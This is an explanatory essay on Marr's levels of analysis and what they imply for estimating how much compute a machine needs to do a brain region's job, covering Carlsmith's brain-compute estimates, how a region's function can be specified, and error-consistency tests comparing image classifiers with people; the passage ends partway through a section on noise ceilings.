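# Marr's levels of analysis and when a machine does the job of a brain region

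## Marr's three levels and the question of compute

Marr's levels of analysis are three ways of describing a system that processes information, such as a brain or a computer: by the function it computes, by the procedure it uses to compute it, and by the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The neuroscientist David Marr set them out in *Vision*, a book on sight published in 1982, after his death, and they remain a standard part of cognitive science. Several researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power a machine would need to do what the human brain does, and some of them start from one part of the brain whose work a machine already seems to do. Whether that is a sound starting point depends on what counts as doing the same work, which differs between Marr's levels.

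Object recognition is the usual test case. By 2020, programs could sort colour photographs into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith 2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), considers one such program, EfficientNet-B2, which performs about 10⁹ arithmetic operations to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the program would need about 10¹⁰ operations a second to keep pace. It seems to replace the visual cortex, which by Carlsmith's estimate holds 1 to 10 percent of the brain's nerve cells. Dividing 10¹⁰ by those fractions gives 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations a second for the whole brain, at most a hundredth of the peak speed of a $10,000 graphics chip of that time.

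Carlsmith goes beyond that division and gives good reasons to distrust it. The visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, and the programs of 2020 failed on some pictures that people find easy. The estimate is still useful because it is so much lower than the one from counting the brain's parts.

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells with brief electrical impulses called spikes. A spike travels along a fibre that branches to meet other neurons at junctions called synapses, where its arrival can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Anatomists and physiologists mark off regions of the brain by their structure, their connections and what their cells respond to. The visual cortex is the region that receives signals from the eye, through a relay deeper in the brain.

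Compute is measured in FLOP/s, or floating point operations per second. A floating point operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Carlsmith points out that this measure is narrow, since a computer also needs memory and the means to move data in and out of it.

The sum above is a rough case of what Carlsmith calls the functional method: find a region whose function a machine can approximate, cost the machine, and scale up to the whole brain. His mechanistic method starts instead from the cells, and estimates the compute for a model of them detailed enough to perform the brain's tasks. If each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, then 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a range that Carlsmith thinks would plausibly cover learning as well,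 though he is less sure of that part. (Both methods look for a sufficient budget, an amount of compute that is enough, and neither finds the least that would do.)

The compute estimate based on the program is between ten and a million times lower than the one based on the cell-by-cell model. The two estimates don't necessarily contradict each other. The program may do the visual cortex's work with a procedure that needs less compute, or it may do only a small part of that work. The cell-by-cell model may also spend compute on biological detail that doesn't affect the result. Marr's levels make it possible to say which of these someone is claiming.

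### The cash register

Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of *Vision*, explains the levels with a supermarket cash register.

At the computational level, the register performs addition, mapping a pair of numbers to a single number, such as 3 and 4 to 7. Marr also asks why it adds rather than, for example, multiplies. He answers that addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase should leave its price unchanged. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Buying an item and then returning it should also cost nothing. Marr states that these conditions define addition, which is slightly too strong, because a register that rolled over to zero at $1,000 would satisfy all of them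 and agree with an ordinary register on every smaller bill. Still, the task determines the function, or nearly does, without reference to how the machine works.

At the algorithmic level, the register needs a way of writing numbers and a set of steps for combining them. Most registers use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry a one when the sum passes nine. Thirty-seven can be written as 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary or XXXVII in Roman numerals, and the choice of format affects which tasks are easy. It is easy to recognize powers of ten in decimal and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. Several procedures may compute the same function even when they use the same format. They can differ in speed, in how well they tolerate errors in the data, and in whether they do many steps at once or one at a time.

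The implementational level concerns the physical parts. An old cash register adds with gears and a newer one with wires and transistors, while a child with a pencil may follow the same column-by-column procedure. Marr's favourite example is a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to play noughts and crosses by a standard method that cannot lose.

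If we know only that two machines compute the same function, we know very little about whether they use the same amount of compute. A cash register can add 285 to 437 by columns, which takes three small additions and two carries, or by counting up from 437 one at a time, which takes 285 steps. Both methods compute addition, and a customer reading the total could not tell which one the register used. A FLOP is a step in a procedure, so we can't estimate how many FLOPs addition takes until we pick a procedure.

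Marr himself compared a piece of the nervous system with a chip. The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, performs the first stage of visual processing. *In Defense of the Approach*, a later chapter of the same book (Marr, 1982), describes part of the retina's work with the formula ∇²G ∗ I. Here I is the image, G is a blur, and ∇² is a second derivative, so the result changes sign wherever brightness changes sharply. Graham Nudd of Hughes Research Laboratories built a silicon chip that computes this at the speed of television pictures. For Marr, the formula, the retina and the chip are alike at the most general level of description. He acknowledged that the retina does much more, including turning light into nerve signals and coping with an enormous range of brightness. He accepted the formula as an adequate description from what he called an unashamedly information-processing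 point of view, but granted that a retinal physiologist would want to know how the tissue computes it.

The scheme began with four levels. Marr discussed it in the spring of 1976 with Tomaso Poggio, a collaborator in Tübingen. As Poggio recalls, they started from an account of the fly's visual system he had written with Werner Reichardt, which had one level for cells and circuits, another for algorithms and a top level for the animal's behaviour. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. This matters for brain-based estimates because a machine can match an animal's behaviour on some task without computing everything the animal's visual system computes.

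Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, put the nature of the computation at the top, followed by the algorithm, the mechanisms and the hardware. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), a working paper from that August, gives adders, multipliers and memories as examples of mechanisms, and the transistors, neurons and synapses that make them up as examples of hardware. By 1982 Marr had combined mechanisms and hardware into a single level. The working paper also has a more useful example for questions about compute than the cash register. The Fourier transform is a mathematical operation that splits a signal into its component frequencies. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will run an algorithm called the fast Fourier transform, whose FLOP can be counted. If the engineer has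 a laser and photographic plates instead, the transform will be done optically, without any floating point operations.

### Levels of analysis and levels of size

Marr's levels are levels of analysis, meaning different questions about the same thing. *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) distinguishes them from levels of organisation, such as molecules, cells, circuits, regions and the whole brain, where a whole is at a higher level than its parts. Marr's questions can be asked at different levels of organisation. For example, a scientist can ask what function a single neuron computes, or what physical parts make up the entire visual cortex.

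The implementational level therefore covers a wide range of sizes. In *Vision*, it includes nerve anatomy, synapses and spikes, and *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* includes everything from molecules to networks. Researchers do get confused about this. *Levels of biological plausibility* discusses whether single-cell recordings and brain scans of blood oxygen, which are simply finer and coarser measurements, belong to different levels of analysis.

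The physical scale of a model can mislead compute estimates. Replacing a model of whole neurons with a model of the molecules inside them adds detail to the description and probably multiplies the FLOP/s many times over, but the new model may still compute the same function by the same steps. The extra detail improves the match only where it affects what the region does.

### How far the levels come apart

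The functional method relies on the idea that a function can be separated from the tissue that computes it. Marr partly agreed. In 1976 he and Poggio called their levels "nearly independent", and in *Vision* the three are "coupled, but only loosely", because each leaves many options open at the others. When an imaginary objector in the later chapter asks whether the levels are really independent, Marr answers "Not really", and explains that the algorithm depends on the hardware as well as on the function. Nerve fibres can grow in three dimensions, so a brain can have about 10⁴ connections for every cell, whereas a conventional chip has about as many connections as switching elements. Brains therefore suit parallel algorithms, while the digital machines of Marr's day suited serial ones.

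The objector then asks what happens if there are two theories of what a process computes, and networks of neurons can implement only the much worse one. Marr concedes that this has probably happened already. Berthold Horn had worked out equations for recovering an object's shape from its shading, and a computer can solve them in simple cases. Marr would not have been surprised if they were unreasonably hard for neurons to solve. People are rather bad at judging shape from shading, perhaps because their brains rely on simplistic assumptions. Here the hardware has affected which function the brain computes, so an estimate of the compute needed to solve Horn's equations would be an estimate for a job the brain does not do.

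Critics take that concession much further. In 2024 the *Journal of Physiology* published a pair of articles on whether neuroscience should keep the framework. Máté Lengyel defended it. Pillow (2024), who had taught the levels for years, argued against it in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*. Pillow agrees that the levels separate neatly in a digital computer. Sorting a list is one problem, quicksort and bubble sort are two procedures for it, and either will run on almost any chip. But a brain, he argues, is a specialised machine that evolved to solve particular problems with a particular architecture. He quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon's point that separating the algorithm from the biology is a mistake to a connectionist, someone who holds that the connections between neurons are the computation. Pillow also cites artificial neural networks, since what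 a network can compute often depends on its wiring and on the rule that trains it. He thinks one could plausibly place a recurrent network, whose units feed back on one another, at any of the three levels.

Researchers also disagree about the number of levels. Pillow notes that a later scheme of Poggio's has seven and adds levels such as learning and evolution, while philosophers who think that algorithm and hardware merge in analogue machines count only two. Peebles and Cooper (2014), introducing eleven papers on the subject in *Thirty years after Marr's Vision*, find that two groups hope to do without the algorithmic level. Some neuroscientists hope to explain behaviour from cells and molecules alone, and some modellers hope to explain it from the ideal solution to the task. On their reading, most of the contributors still want to keep the algorithmic level.

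Bechtel and Shagrir give the best reason for keeping Marr's distinction between levels. They accept that the levels constrain one another in both directions, since the environment limits which procedures would be useful and the available components limit which could be built. But some patterns of organisation behave alike whatever they are made of. For example, two elements that suppress each other form a switch over a broad range of settings. The switch needs a strong input to turn on and stays on until the input falls well below that strength. Biologists found this pattern in the circuits that control genes, and a modeller can work out how it behaves without knowing which molecules are involved. If brains contain such patterns, a machine could copy one without copying the cells.

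Much of this quarrel is about how to study the brain, which a compute estimate doesn't need to settle. Pillow's complaint that Marr favoured the computational level may well be fair, but two procedures can still compute the same function, as Pillow's own sorting example shows. The blurring of algorithm and hardware is harder to set aside. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply Marr's scheme to the networks behind chatbots and find it useful, but they also grant that neural networks blur the line between the lower two levels. They place a network's artificial neurons and weights (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) at the implementational level. But a chip treats those weights as numbers to multiply and add, so they are part of a procedure that many different chips could run, and a FLOP count measures that procedure.

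The same ambiguity applies to the brain's wiring. If the pattern of synapses is only the hardware for some simpler procedure, a model with a term for every synapse may use far more compute than it needs. If Movshon's connectionist is right, that model is the procedure written out. An image classifier that uses little compute and has different wiring then follows another procedure, though it might still compute the same function. A match in function would be enough to estimate how much compute can suffice for that function, but it would reveal little about how much the brain's procedure requires.

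Even that fallback assumes that someone can state the function, and Pillow doubts this for object recognition, where the functional method often starts. He grants that Marr's order of work succeeds for some problems. In 1948, for example, Lloyd Jeffress proposed that the brain could find the direction of a sound by delaying the signals from the two ears and comparing them, long before anyone had evidence of such circuits. But Pillow finds it difficult to formulate a meaningful description of object recognition at the computational level. The programs that now do it well came from training on large collections of pictures, while Marr's own proposals for vision produced little progress. Carlsmith met the same difficulty when estimating the classifier's compute. The classifier has 1,000 categories, fewer than a person can recognise, but he could not see, even in principle, how to put a limit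 on the number for people.

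## Specifying what a brain region does

Carlsmith's trouble with the number of categories can arise for any region. Judging whether a machine does a region's job requires a description of that job, and there is usually more than one way to write it. Rosa Cao, a philosopher at Stanford, doubts that any of them is uniquely correct. Carlsmith interviewed her for his report, and Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019* (2019) summarises her views. She can imagine many computational models of the brain, each reproducing a certain kind of behaviour, to within a certain error, in certain circumstances. A modeller therefore has to choose the relationship between inputs and outputs before asking which biological processes the model must include. Otherwise two people can argue about whether a machine matches a region while having different jobs in mind.

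### Tasks and signals

The "function" of a region can mean a task that neuroscientists attribute to it, such as recognising objects. A machine that does the task as well as the animal or person is a performance match. "Function" can also mean the region's input-output function, which is the mapping from the signals it receives to the signals it sends, including their timing. A machine that reproduces those outgoing signals, within a stated tolerance, is an output match.

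A task done by the whole brain is fairly easy to check. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, treats a task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs. One of his examples is to read a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, produce code that solves it. Anyone can inspect the description and the code, because both are outside the head. But the inputs and outputs of a region in the middle of the brain are mostly spikes, and "recognising objects" is somebody's interpretation of them.

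The interpretation can be slightly wrong. Marr (1982) points out in *Vision* that a frog's visual system really detects small, moving, black spots of about the right size, though it is natural to describe it as detecting flies. Suppose an engineer replaced it with a camera and a program that recognises flies by their wings and bodies. At a pond where nearly every small, moving, black spot is a fly, the frog would catch as many flies as before, so the machine would be a performance match. But if someone dangled a black bead on a thread, the frog's own cells would have responded, while the machine would send nothing. The machine would fail as an output match because it detects flies more accurately than the frog's own visual system did.

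Marr complains of a similar mistake about single cells. Researchers called some cells in the visual system blob detectors, even though those cells also respond to a line, an edge or two blobs.

An engineer who only wants to catch flies has no reason to copy the frog's mistake of treating beads as flies. The functional method is stricter, because scaling up to the whole brain makes sense only if the machine does everything the region does. An image classifier may be a performance match for labelling photographs, but the estimate should also include the compute for the visual cortex's part in movement. The method therefore requires either an output match or a list of tasks that covers all of the region's work.

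### Where the region ends

That list is short for a few parts of the nervous system. Markus Meister, who studies the retina at the California Institute of Technology, thinks researchers can state the retina's function fairly unambiguously. He explains why in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019). All visual input to the brain comes from the retina, which turns light into nerve signals and does some initial processing on them. Information flows through it almost entirely in one direction, although a few fibres carry feedback whose purpose is an open question. Meister thinks researchers can be just as clear about the function of circuits near the muscles, such as those that produce the rhythms of walking.

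Meister is much less hopeful about the interior of the brain. Neuroscientists have long tried to give each region an understandable role, such as "the anterior cingulate cortex is for X". He doesn't expect this to succeed very well, because the regions are massively interconnected and a signal injected into one turns up in many others.

Large recordings partly support him. For *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, twelve laboratories recorded from 621,733 neurons across 279 brain areas in 139 mice performing a decision-making task. Signals about what a mouse saw appeared briefly in the classical visual areas and then spread to parts of the midbrain and hindbrain, which also carried signals about its choice. Activity correlated with the coming movement almost everywhere, and responses to reward were widespread. *Multiregion neuronal activity*, a review of earlier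 experiments of this kind, describes movement signals even in the primary visual cortex and notes that the location and content of such signals depend on what the animal is doing.

The regions are still not interchangeable. *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas* (Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues, 2025) used video of mice to predict the activity of more than 50,000 neurons. Movement signals differed between areas and were stronger close to the motor periphery, the part of the nervous system nearest the muscles. A correlation with movement also does not make movement part of a region's job. The visual cortex might use the signal, perhaps to discount motion the animal causes, or the signal might reach it and have no useful effect.

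Interconnection is a more serious problem for a performance match than for an output match. One can draw a boundary round any lump of tissue, list the fibres that cross it, and ask how the outgoing signals depend on the incoming ones. That question has an answer even if the lump has no task of its own. But every fibre that crosses the boundary carries another signal for the machine to handle, so it helps to choose a boundary that cuts few connections.

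The test is also harder when a region's outputs affect its later inputs, because a recording of those inputs partly reflects the region's own behaviour. If an experimenter replays the recording to a machine, the machine's errors don't affect what it receives next. This feedback can also run through the outside world. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, point out that the visual system directs some of the eye movements that determine what it sees next. Testing a machine on a fixed set of photographs leaves out that part of the job.

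Shagrir and Bechtel also show how research can change the boundary between one job and another. In 1983 Mishkin, Ungerleider and Macko described two streams of visual processing beyond the primary visual cortex, one for identifying an object and the other for locating it. Milner and Goodale later argued that the "where" stream identifies possible actions. A specification of vision from 1980 would probably have treated the work of both streams as one job. The two streams are not fully separate, since they connect at several points.

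### Signals, conditions and timing

Once the boundary is in place, someone has to decide what counts as a signal crossing it. Spikes are the obvious candidates, but Carlsmith describes several others. Neurons release chemicals that diffuse between cells and influence whole groups of them. Some neurons in early sensory systems release transmitter continuously, in amounts that depend on their voltage, without needing to spike. At an electrical synapse, channels join two cells and current can flow both ways, so a synapse that crosses the boundary is both an input and an output. Carlsmith's sense is that experts consider electrical synapses relatively minor, but whoever writes the specification still has to decide whether to include them.

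The right signal also has to reach the right fibre. When Meister spoke to Carlsmith in 2019, researchers had worked on artificial retinas for thirty years, but people with the implants were still functionally blind. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, people in the field generally agree that they could compute spike trains that would let the brain see if they could connect to each optic nerve fibre individually, so Meister did not blame the computation. Each electrode instead stimulates many fibres, and nobody knows in advance which ones. This is a serious problem because the human retina has about 20 types of output cell, which do very different things. That count comes from E.J. Chichilnisky, who is developing an artificial retina at Stanford, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020* (2020).

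Chichilnisky is also wary of claiming a match over the full range of conditions, because showing a retina every possible stimulus would take lifetimes. His laboratory had recorded from about 500,000 output cells, roughly half as many as a retina contains, and had collected about 50 billion spikes. He thought even this might not be enough.

Some conditions are easy to miss because they lie between the ones experimenters usually test. Eve Marder of Brandeis University studies the stomatogastric ganglion, a circuit of about 30 neurons that controls muscles in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020), she explains that the circuit's three-phase rhythm is not too difficult to model, but that most models fail to capture the smooth transitions between modes of operation, which she regards as centrally important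 to understanding brains. An animal that breaks from a walk into a run should not fall over or stop breathing. A model that fell over at every such change could still meet a specification that covered only walking and running.

It is also unclear how exact the match has to be. Meister estimated that the best retinal models explained about 80 percent of the variance in the cells' responses to natural scenes. Some of the rest may be noise that no model could predict, and some may be information that the brain uses. Chichilnisky concedes that researchers often can't tell whether a given inaccuracy matters or a person would never notice it.

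Timing affects the compute estimate. The retina's immediate response to light takes about ten milliseconds, while its adaptation to changes in lighting takes from seconds to many minutes. A digital model recalculates its state at each time step. In Carlsmith's comparison of neuron models, the steps range from 10 milliseconds for a very simple model to 0.1 milliseconds for a fairly detailed one. Steps one-tenth as long require ten times as many updates, so requiring finer timing than the region's job needs will inflate the FLOP/s estimate.

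Sometimes the job doesn't include learning. Carlsmith observes that tying your shoes takes little learning once you know how, and that many tasks end before some of the brain's slower changes could have any effect. An estimate of the computation those tasks need can omit the slower changes. The retina may be unusually easy to specify, since people have looked there for sophisticated learning, such as the storage of images, without finding it.

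Marder is sceptical of separating fast and slow processes because she thinks they constantly influence each other. Neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how groups of neurons behave, can take hundreds of milliseconds to act, and other changes take hours. A modeller can hold the slow processes fixed only over some chosen period, so anyone who excludes learning from a region's job has to state how long the machine must match the region.

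### What the "why" adds

With enough of these requirements, only a living copy of the region would pass, so someone has to decide which details to drop. According to Open Philanthropy's notes on Marder, nobody can judge which details are essential without knowing the circuit's job, and for most of the brain researchers don't know it. Marder keeps working on the crab's stomach circuit because she knows exactly what it does and can measure whether it is working. Meister gives the example of the hippocampus, a region deep in the brain, where scientists can record spikes but can't tell which of their features are essential and which are accidents of implementation.

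Marr's computational level lets us make that distinction. On Shagrir and Bechtel's reading, a computational theory has two parts, as in Marr's account of the cash register. The "what" is the mathematical function, such as addition, and the "why" is whatever in the environment makes that function suit the task. Philosophers have often neglected the why. Frances Egan, for example, holds that the theory consists only of the mathematics, and that any account of what the numbers represent is a gloss on it. Shagrir and Bechtel think she describes the what very well, but reply that Marr was not content with the formula for the retina's filter. He insisted that anyone who calls the places where the filter's output changes sign "edges" must explain why they deserve the name.

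The main example is matching what the two eyes see. An object appears in slightly different positions in the two views, and the size of the difference helps show how far away it is. To measure the difference, the visual system first has to pair each element in the left view with the element in the right view that comes from the same object. Four dots in each view allow 16 pairs, only four of which are correct.

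Marr and Poggio proposed that the system computes a pairing in which each dot pairs with at most one dot in the other view, and the difference in position varies smoothly almost everywhere. This is the right function because of two facts about the world, not because of anything in the images themselves. A point on a surface can be in only one place at a time, and most surfaces are smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. In a world full of spiky objects, a brain could compute the same function and fail to find the true pairs. Shagrir describes the general idea in *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* as a similarity between the mathematical relations among the cells and those among the things the cells represent.

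Someone writing a specification can use this explanation to decide what to measure. If the pairing matters because it reveals depth, the specification should include the pairs and the accuracy of the differences between them. It can leave out the order in which the cells arrive at the answer, provided the answer comes in time. Many other features of a region are regular and measurable but not part of its job. Shagrir and Bechtel mention the long effort to explain animal heat, which ended around 1930 when biologists realised that heat was a waste product and not a source of energy for work. A brain region also gives off heat, but a machine can do the region's job without matching it.

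It is not always easy to find out why a brain region computes what it does. Poggio thought that general knowledge of the physical world was enough, such as the fact that two solid objects can't be in the same place. Shagrir and Bechtel disagree, and their examples are persuasive. Lee and Reddish showed in 1981 that the rate at which the view expands indicates how soon a diving gannet will hit the water, even though the bird is accelerating. That would be hard to guess from general knowledge alone. Shagrir and Bechtel find it much more difficult to state any mathematical function for the memory of past events, partly because what people recall depends on the situation in which they recall it.

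Another risk is specifying an ideal region instead of the real one. The environment determines which computations a mechanism needs to perform, but Bechtel and Shagrir add that the mechanism may fail to perform them. Knowing why a region needs to perform a computation can show which details are worth measuring, but it doesn't replace measuring them.

### A specification for an imaginary region

One circuit for which researchers can give both the what and the why helps to control the eyes. When the head turns, a reflex moves the eyes so that the world stays still on the retina. As Shagrir and Bechtel describe it, the circuit receives brief signals about the eye's velocity and produces lasting signals about its position. To get from velocity to position, it has to add up the velocity over time, which is integration in the sense of calculus:

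E(t) = E(0) + ∫₀ᵗ v(s) ds

Here E is the eye's position in degrees and v is its velocity in degrees per second. Researchers think the same circuit also serves other eye movements, such as following a moving object.

A simplified region of this kind, with invented numbers, might have 1,000 output fibres. Each fires 100 times a second when the eye looks straight ahead, and two more times a second for every degree the eye turns to the right. The animal sees clearly as long as its eye is within half a degree of the correct position.

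Those facts settle several entries in the specification. If the head turns at 100 degrees a second, a delay of 5 milliseconds would by itself put the eye half a degree behind, so a limit of 2 milliseconds is reasonable. Suppose each fibre's firing rate varies at random by about 16 spikes a second, equivalent to 8 degrees. The eye muscles respond to the average of all 1,000 fibres. If the fibres vary independently, averaging reduces the variation by a factor of the square root of 1,000, or about 32, leaving a quarter of a degree. The animal can see clearly despite the noise, so the specification can leave out the exact timing of spikes in any one fibre as a detail of the hardware.

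| | Performance match | Output match |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the view still when the head turns | Supply the eye muscles with the eye's position |
| Boundary | Any device between a motion sensor and an eye or camera | The cells that store eye position, without the motor neurons they drive |
| Inputs | Head velocity | Spikes on 200 fibres carrying eye velocity and 50 carrying feedback |
| Outputs | Direction of gaze | Spikes on 1,000 identified fibres |
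| Conditions | Head turns of up to 100° per second, gaze within 30° of straight ahead, then 2 seconds of holding still | The same, and following a moving object with the head still |
| Time step | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond |
| Allowed delay | 2 milliseconds | 2 milliseconds |
| Allowed error | 0.5° in gaze | 0.5° in the position given by the average of all fibres; 5 spikes per second in each fibre's average rate over repeated trials; spike times free |
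| Learning | Excluded; the match must last 10 minutes | Excluded; the match must last 10 minutes |

The requirement to hold still for two seconds can change the verdict. For example, a machine's stored position might leak away at 10 percent a second. After a turn of 0.3 seconds at full speed, which should bring the eye to 30 degrees, the eye would be about 0.45 degrees short, and the machine would pass if the test ended there. Over the next two seconds, the eye would drift by more than 5 degrees.

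The choice of column has an even larger effect on compute. For a performance match, a program could multiply the velocity by the length of the time step and add the result to the stored position. That is 2 FLOP every millisecond, or 2,000 FLOP/s. For an output match, it would also have to add up the signals on 250 input fibres and work out what each of the 1,000 output fibres should do. At 3 FLOP for each output fibre, the total is about 3 million FLOP/s. If the region made up a thousandth of the animal's brain, the estimate for the whole brain would be 2 million FLOP/s when scaled up from the performance match and about 3 billion when scaled up from the output match.

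## Testing whether a machine matches the region's function

Nobody has a specification for a real brain region as complete as the one for the imaginary eye-movement circuit, so researchers comparing a machine with a region rely on four main kinds of evidence. Roughly from weakest to strongest, these are equal accuracy on a benchmark, the same errors on the same items, successful prediction of the region's recorded activity, and successful replacement of the region in a living animal or person. Accuracy and errors can establish only a performance match, while recordings and replacement provide evidence about an output match. The ranking is only rough because a machine can predict recordings well and still make different errors.

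### Equal accuracy on a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of items with agreed answers, and accuracy is the share of items a person or machine gets right. Image classifiers caught up with people on ordinary photographs years ago. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) reports about 96 percent accuracy for both on pictures from ImageNet, the collection with 1,000 categories.

A machine that passes is a performance match for those photographs, and its FLOP/s are enough to label them that well. But the person in the comparison used a whole brain to look at the picture, decide and respond, so it takes other evidence to show how much of that work the visual cortex did. High scores also make differences in method hard to detect. If a person and a machine each get 96 of 100 pictures right, they must both be right on at least 92 of them, even if their methods have little in common.

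A machine can also match people on ordinary photographs but do worse than them on other kinds of pictures, so testing only photographs would miss the difference. Geirhos and colleagues analysed an experiment with silhouettes, made by filling an object's outline with black. People saw each one for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. They were right 75 percent of the time, while the classifiers averaged 54 percent.

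### Equal errors on the same items

Two systems with the same accuracy can fail on different pictures. A machine with the same input-output function as a person's visual system would fail on the same pictures as that person, apart from errors that vary from one occasion to the next. Comparing errors picture by picture is therefore a stricter test than comparing overall accuracy.

Some agreement will happen by chance, and error consistency is a score that allows for it. Suppose two observers are right on fractions p₁ and p₂ of the pictures. If their errors are unrelated, the fraction on which they agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong, should be about

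c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If c_obs is the agreement that the experimenter observes, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A score of 1 means the observers fail on exactly the same pictures. A score of 0 means they agree as often as chance would predict, and a negative score means they agree less often than that.

For example, a person and a machine might each label 100 pictures and each get 80 right:

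| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 74 | 6 |
| Person wrong | 6 | 14 |

They agree on 88 of the 100 pictures. Chance would give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, or 68 pictures, so κ is (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.625. If they had shared 4 errors instead of 14, they would have agreed on 68 pictures and κ would be zero, although both would still have scored 80 percent.

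Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ as a rate of copying. When two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of pictures on which one would have to copy the other's result, responding independently on the rest, to produce their level of agreement. The machine in the example behaves as if it copied the person's result on 62.5 percent of the pictures.

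In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared the errors of people with those of sixteen convolutional networks. These networks, the usual type of image classifier at the time, detect small local patterns and combine them into larger ones. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, the average consistency between two people's errors was 0.331, but between people and a standard network called ResNet-50 it was 0.068. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, scored 0.080. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or on the pictures with conflicting textures. The networks also agreed with one another more than people did with each other.

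Different tests of whether a machine matches a brain region can disagree. CORnet-S was a network with feedback connections, designed to resemble the primate visual system. It did very well on Brain-Score, which ranks networks partly by how well their activity predicts the firing of neurons in monkeys. Yet its error consistency was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. It had become better at predicting neurons, but its errors were no more humanlike than those of an ordinary classifier.

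Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and these networks very likely use different algorithms. That seems right, but the simpler conclusion from the errors is that the networks were not computing the same function as people. Even identical errors wouldn't rule out different algorithms, as Pillow's two ways of sorting a list illustrate.

In 2021 Geirhos and others compared 52 models with people on 17 kinds of altered picture, and Klein and colleagues later calculated the uncertainty in the scores. Their analysis still showed a gap between people and machines, but the experiments had too few human responses to measure many of the differences between models. Even with 400 pictures, the uncertainty in a single comparison can span 0.2, roughly the size of the human-machine gap in that study.

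κ can also be low when a machine is more accurate than people. Suppose a person gets 75 of 100 pictures right and a machine gets 95, and the person also got all five of the machine's errors wrong. They agree on 80 pictures and would agree on 72.5 by chance, so κ is only 0.27. A perfect machine would score zero against anyone who makes mistakes. Klein and colleagues worry that a machine may seem unlike people merely because it is better, so they recommend pictures hard enough that people get half of them wrong. κ then measures copying regardless of the machine's accuracy. Greater accuracy is still a difference in function, as it was for the fly detector that ignored beads, though it may be harmless.

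The newest results disagree about whether better machines resemble brains more closely. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, looked at three benchmarks and found that networks' resemblance to primate vision had levelled off, and in some cases fallen, as their accuracy reached or passed the human level. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) used brain scans and reports that networks that did better on ImageNet also matched the human visual cortex more closely. Both findings could be correct, since the measurements differ.

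In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reused the altered pictures from 2021 and grouped them by how hard people found them. In 11 of the 65 conditions, people did no better than chance, so their errors were mostly guesses, which a machine can hardly match. The models typically beat people on clear pictures, but on altered ones no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. Convolutional networks were fairly human-like under mild alterations, but their consistency with people fell almost to zero under heavy blurring or noise. Under mild alterations, when a person and a model were both wrong, several models chose the same wrong label nearly as often as a second person did. Models trained on pictures together with text did best overall. These came from the CLIP and BLIP families, which are several years older than the leading AI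 systems of 2026, so newer systems might score differently.

Copying more of the brain's early visual processing may help a machine classify pictures more as people do. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) describes a classifier whose early stages imitate V2, the second area of the visual cortex. Its errors were more human-like than those of every comparison network with the same architecture, and it handled altered pictures better.

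The alterations also have to be unfamiliar to the machine. Many networks now train on enormous collections of pictures from the web, and *LAION-C* (2025) supplies new distortions meant to fall outside their training data. But however good the pictures are, this kind of test compares labels, not the spikes that leave the visual cortex.

### Predicting the region's recorded activity

An experimenter can record a region's spikes while an animal watches a film, fit a model to them, then check whether the model predicts the responses to a new film. Researchers have fitted networks to cells in the retina this way. No model will predict a recording perfectly, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the same film plays. The noise ceiling is the best score a model could reach given that variation.

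One way to estimate it is to show the film N times and compare the response in a single showing with the average over all of them. Averaging cancels noise but leaves the part of the response that the film reliably causes. If V₁ is the typical variance of the response over the course of one showing, and V̄ is the variance of the averaged response, the ceiling is

CC_max = √[(N × V̄ − V₁) / ((N − 1) × V̄)]

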